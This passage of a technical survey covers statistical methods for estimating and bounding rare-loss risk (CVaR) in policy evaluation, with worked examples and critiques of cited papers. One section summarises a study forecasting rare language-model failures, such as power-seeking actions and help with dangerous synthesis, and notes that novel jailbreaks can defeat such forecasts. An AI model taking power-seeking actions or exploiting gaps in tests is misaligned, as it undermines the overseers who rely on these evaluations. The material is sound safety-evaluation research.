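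In adaptive methods, the evaluator tries to learn the proposal from the samples. This is circular, because a good proposal depends on the tail that the evaluator is trying to find. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Asness, Keith and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on this problem, including an approach by Deo and Murthy that builds the proposal from less rare samples.

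Asness and colleagues search for the decision with the lowest CVaR over a fixed list of scenarios. Their method alternates between improving the decision on scenarios drawn from a proposal distribution and changing that distribution to give more probability to scenarios in which the decision does badly. With 10,000 equally likely scenarios and α = 0.01, the ideal proposal would give probability 0.01 to each of the 100 worst scenarios and none to the rest. But if the method restricted itself to 100 scenarios too early, it could choose the wrong ones and never draw the others. They therefore keep every scenario's probability above zero during the search.

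They prove that the method converges if the loss is a convex function of the decision. If every step is exact, doubling the step size each round roughly halves the bound on the remaining error each round. They also report better performance than other sampling-based methods on problems that include investment portfolios and a standard type of classifier. The fixed list is a serious limitation for an evaluator with a single policy, because reweighting recorded rollouts cannot produce a failure if the list contains none.

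### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses moderately large losses to estimate how often larger ones occur. The evaluator chooses a threshold u below the VaR and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed u:

P(L − u > y | L > u) ≈ (1 + γy/β)^(−1/γ)

Here β sets the scale and γ is the tail index from the second section. If γ is negative, the fitted losses have a maximum. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies this shape for all common continuous distributions as u approaches the largest possible loss. If a fraction ζ of the losses exceeds u, the fit gives

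VaR = u + (β/γ) × ((ζ/α)^γ − 1)

CVaR = (VaR + β − γu)/(1 − γ)

The CVaR formula requires γ to be below 1. When γ is 0, VaR is u + β ln(ζ/α) and CVaR is VaR + β.

The Pareto losses from the second section, which exceed x with probability 1/x³, follow this shape exactly. In a sample of 1,000 rollouts, about 100 exceed a threshold of 2.15. The correct parameters for that threshold are γ = 1/3 and β = 0.72, which give the true CVaR of 15 at α = 0.001. Fitting both parameters by maximum likelihood gives a CVaR estimate with a standard error of about 6, compared with about 9 for the direct estimate, which is just the largest observed loss. The fit therefore saves a little over half of the rollouts. Most of the remaining error comes from estimating γ. If the evaluator knew γ, the standard error would fall to about 1.7.

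The result is an estimate, not a bound, because the true tail rarely has exactly the fitted shape. For standard normal losses with a threshold at the worst 10%, matching the mean and variance of the excesses with unlimited data gives γ = −0.16 and β = 0.55. The fitted CVaR is then 3.29 at α = 0.001 and 3.72 at α = 0.0001, while the true values are 3.37 and 3.96. The fitted distribution also has a maximum of 4.67, although normal losses have none. A higher threshold would improve the fit but leave fewer losses to estimate it from. No threshold can account for a separate kind of failure that never occurs in the data.

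In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019), Troop, Godin and Yu automated the choice of threshold. Their procedure tries 50 thresholds between the 70th and 99.9th percentiles of the observed losses and selects one with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. They compared the resulting CVaR estimate with a sample average of the tail in 1,000 simulated campaigns of 5,000 losses each. At their level of α = 0.001, even a complete campaign had only about five losses in the tail.

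For most of the distributions Troop and colleagues tried, the extreme value estimate was the worse of the two early in a campaign and the better one later. As a campaign went on, it became the closer estimate in most campaigns before its root-mean-square error became smaller, which suggests that it occasionally missed by a very large amount. Troop and colleagues suggest that the cause is the factor 1/(1−γ), which becomes huge when an early estimate of γ is close to 1, even though they had already excluded estimates above 0.9.

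The paper's results for log-normal losses need checking, because its formula for the true CVaR has an extra √2. For a standard log-normal loss at α = 0.001, the formula gives about 195 instead of 30. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it compared both methods with the wrong CVaR.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used the same kind of estimate to train neural networks to hedge a call option by adjusting a holding of the underlying share on each of 63 days. The share starts at 100 and the option's strike price is 140. The share price occasionally jumps, which can cause a large loss. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one policy to minimise the direct estimate of CVaR at α = 0.001 and another to minimise the extreme value estimate, and kept everything else the same.

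| Hedging loss | Direct estimate | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100,000 ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths were those with the highest 0.1% of option payoffs. The advantage on these paths persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths between 50,000 and 400,000, but neither method clearly improved with more data.

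The test selects paths by the option's payoff rather than by each policy's own loss, so it doesn't measure CVaR. In a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods reached a similar CVaR on validation data after about 20 of 50 passes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the results on extreme paths don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. They also prove that their estimate converges to the true CVaR only if the tail above the threshold is exactly generalised Pareto, and point out that passing a goodness-of-fit test doesn't establish this.

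### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Extreme value theory needs outcomes that vary, so it has nothing to fit when a language model gives 1,000 harmless replies and each is recorded only as "no failure". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each test query by its elicitation probability, which is the estimated probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response. A query with a probability of one in a million will almost never cause a failure in a test, but it is more likely to do so than a query with a probability of one in a trillion.

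Jones and colleagues convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and use the highest scores to extrapolate to a larger number of queries. Under extreme value theory, the top scores should rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. They report that they could predict the emergence of such behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, for example from a thousand to a million.

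The estimate depends heavily on the slope. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the top score rises by 0.69 for every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a million queries has a probability of about 18%. If it rises by 0.46, the probability is about 3%.

The gain comes from measuring near misses, so it depends on future failures following the same pattern. If users later send a kind of query that the test set lacks, such as a new jailbreak, the forecast can be far too low. The method also estimates only the probability of a failure, not its severity, so calculating a CVaR would require a loss for each behaviour.

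### Moment bounds for heavy tails

For log-normal losses the exponential bound is infinite, but bounds that use powers of the loss are finite. The simplest uses the mean and standard deviation:

CVaR_α(L) ≤ mean + standard deviation × √((1−α)/α)

CVaR is the mean of the loss L under the worst allowed weights ξ, so it exceeds the ordinary mean by E[(ξ − 1)(L − mean)]. This is at most the product of the standard deviations of ξ and L. Because ξ has a mean of 1 and never exceeds 1/α, its variance is at most 1/α − 1, so CVaR exceeds the mean by at most √(1/α − 1) standard deviations of L.

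If losses are never negative, any power k of at least 1 gives another bound:

CVaR_α(L) ≤ (E[L^k]/α)^(1/k)

The proof is the same as for the exponential bound, with L^k in place of exp(θL). The next table gives both bounds for a standard log-normal loss, whose kth moment is exp(k²/2).

| Level α | True CVaR | Mean and standard deviation | Power bound, k = 2 | Power bound, best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
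| 0.01 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| 0.001 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 41.1 |
| 0.0001 | 54.0 | 218 | 272 | 73.1 |

The best power is about 3.0 at α = 0.01 and 4.3 at α = 0.0001. These are the same as the best rates θ found for normal losses in the fourth section, because a power bound on L is an exponential bound on ln L, which is normally distributed here.

The power bound also takes many samples to estimate when its moments are computed from data. Estimating it to within about 10% takes 1,340 rollouts at k = 2 and 90,000 at k = 3, and the estimate can be below the true CVaR. The bounds are only conservative if the moments come from a model or some other reliable limit.

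Moment bounds can also be tighter than the exponential bound when both are finite. For the policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, at α = 0.01, the bound from the mean and standard deviation is 0.32, while the best exponential bound is 0.75. The power bound with k = 1 is the mean divided by α, or 0.1, which equals the true CVaR.

### Certificates from simulator rollouts

An evaluator who has a simulator but doesn't know the tail's shape can get a guarantee from a distribution-free certificate. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives upper confidence bounds for the mean, VaR, CVaR and failure probability of a robot's policy. The bounds depend only on the observed losses, so they apply however complicated the robot is.

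Their CVaR bound is equivalent to the one by Thomas and Learned-Miller in the third section, which needs a known maximum loss and about 15,000 rollouts at α = 0.01 to be informative. Certifying VaR takes far fewer rollouts because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are. With 299 rollouts, the largest observed loss is a 95% upper confidence bound on VaR at α = 0.01, and the evaluator doesn't need to know the maximum possible loss.

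Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated robots with 100 rollouts per certificate, 80% confidence and α = 0.3. Each type of bound held in at least 80% of 1,000 repetitions, although they describe the CVaR bound as somewhat loose. This test gives little evidence about rare tails. At α = 0.01 and the same confidence, the CVaR bound would equal the maximum loss until there were about 8,000 rollouts.

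A certificate for one policy is not valid for the best of several. Suppose an evaluator computes independent 95% bounds for 20 policies and selects the policy with the lowest bound. The chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 64%, and a policy whose bound is too low is more likely to be selected. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring more confidence in each bound. Dividing δ by 20 raises the minimum for the VaR certificate from 299 to 597 rollouts per policy.

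The certificates also assume that the simulator matches reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it never does, and derive wider bounds that still hold if the simulator differs from reality by up to a specified amount.

### Bounds from a cheaper model

A limit on the difference between two models also lets an evaluator run a cheap model in place of an expensive one. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, derive such bounds for planning under partial observation, where a robot can't see its exact state and has to maintain probabilities over the possibilities. Let X be the loss under the original model and Y the loss under the cheaper one. Suppose that the probability of exceeding any given loss is at most ε higher for X than for Y, and that neither loss can exceed b. If ε is below α, then

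CVaR_α(X) ≤ (ε/α) × b + (1 − ε/α) × CVaR_{α−ε}(Y)

The bound of Thomas and Learned-Miller is a special case, with the observed losses as the cheaper model and the sampling error as ε.

For example, suppose the surrogate model has a failure probability of 0.001 and a loss of 1 per failure. At α = 0.01, its CVaR is 0.1. The bound on the original model's CVaR is then 0.2 if ε is 0.001, 0.6 if ε is 0.005, and 1, the maximum loss, once ε reaches 0.01. The surrogate therefore has to be accurate to within a small fraction of α for the bound to be useful.

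This is hard to achieve over many steps, because Pariente and Indelman obtain ε by summing the expected differences between the models at each step. Differences of 0.001 per step add up to 0.01 after ten steps, which makes the bound useless at α = 0.01. If the evaluator also estimates the simplified model's CVaR from rollouts, the sampling error adds to ε. The evaluator then needs at least as many rollouts as for an ordinary certificate, but each one takes less computation.

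A planner can use the bounds to discard an action if its lowest possible CVaR is above the highest possible CVaR of another. Pariente and Indelman report substantial speedups on several test problems. To tighten the bounds, they also propose replacing the maximum loss b with the largest loss in the sample, which is unsafe for rare failures. Suppose the two models are identical and one run in 10,000 has a loss of 1. The CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.01, but 90% of campaigns of 1,000 rollouts have no failures and give a bound of 0. This contradicts the probability of about 99% with which the bound should hold under their theorem for δ = 0.01, so the theorem can't be right in this case.

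Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, plan under partial observation without estimating the tail of the whole run's cost. They apply CVaR at each step to the robot's uncertainty about its current state, then minimise the expected total of these costs. The bound on the error from sampling future steps doesn't depend on α, so a standard planner works at any level. The bound on the error from representing the robot's beliefs with a finite number of samples still has a factor of 1/α. However, this total measures a different risk from the CVaR of the whole run's cost. If a robot knows exactly where it is and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of skidding off a ledge on its next move, the method weights the cost of the fall by that probability, whatever α is.
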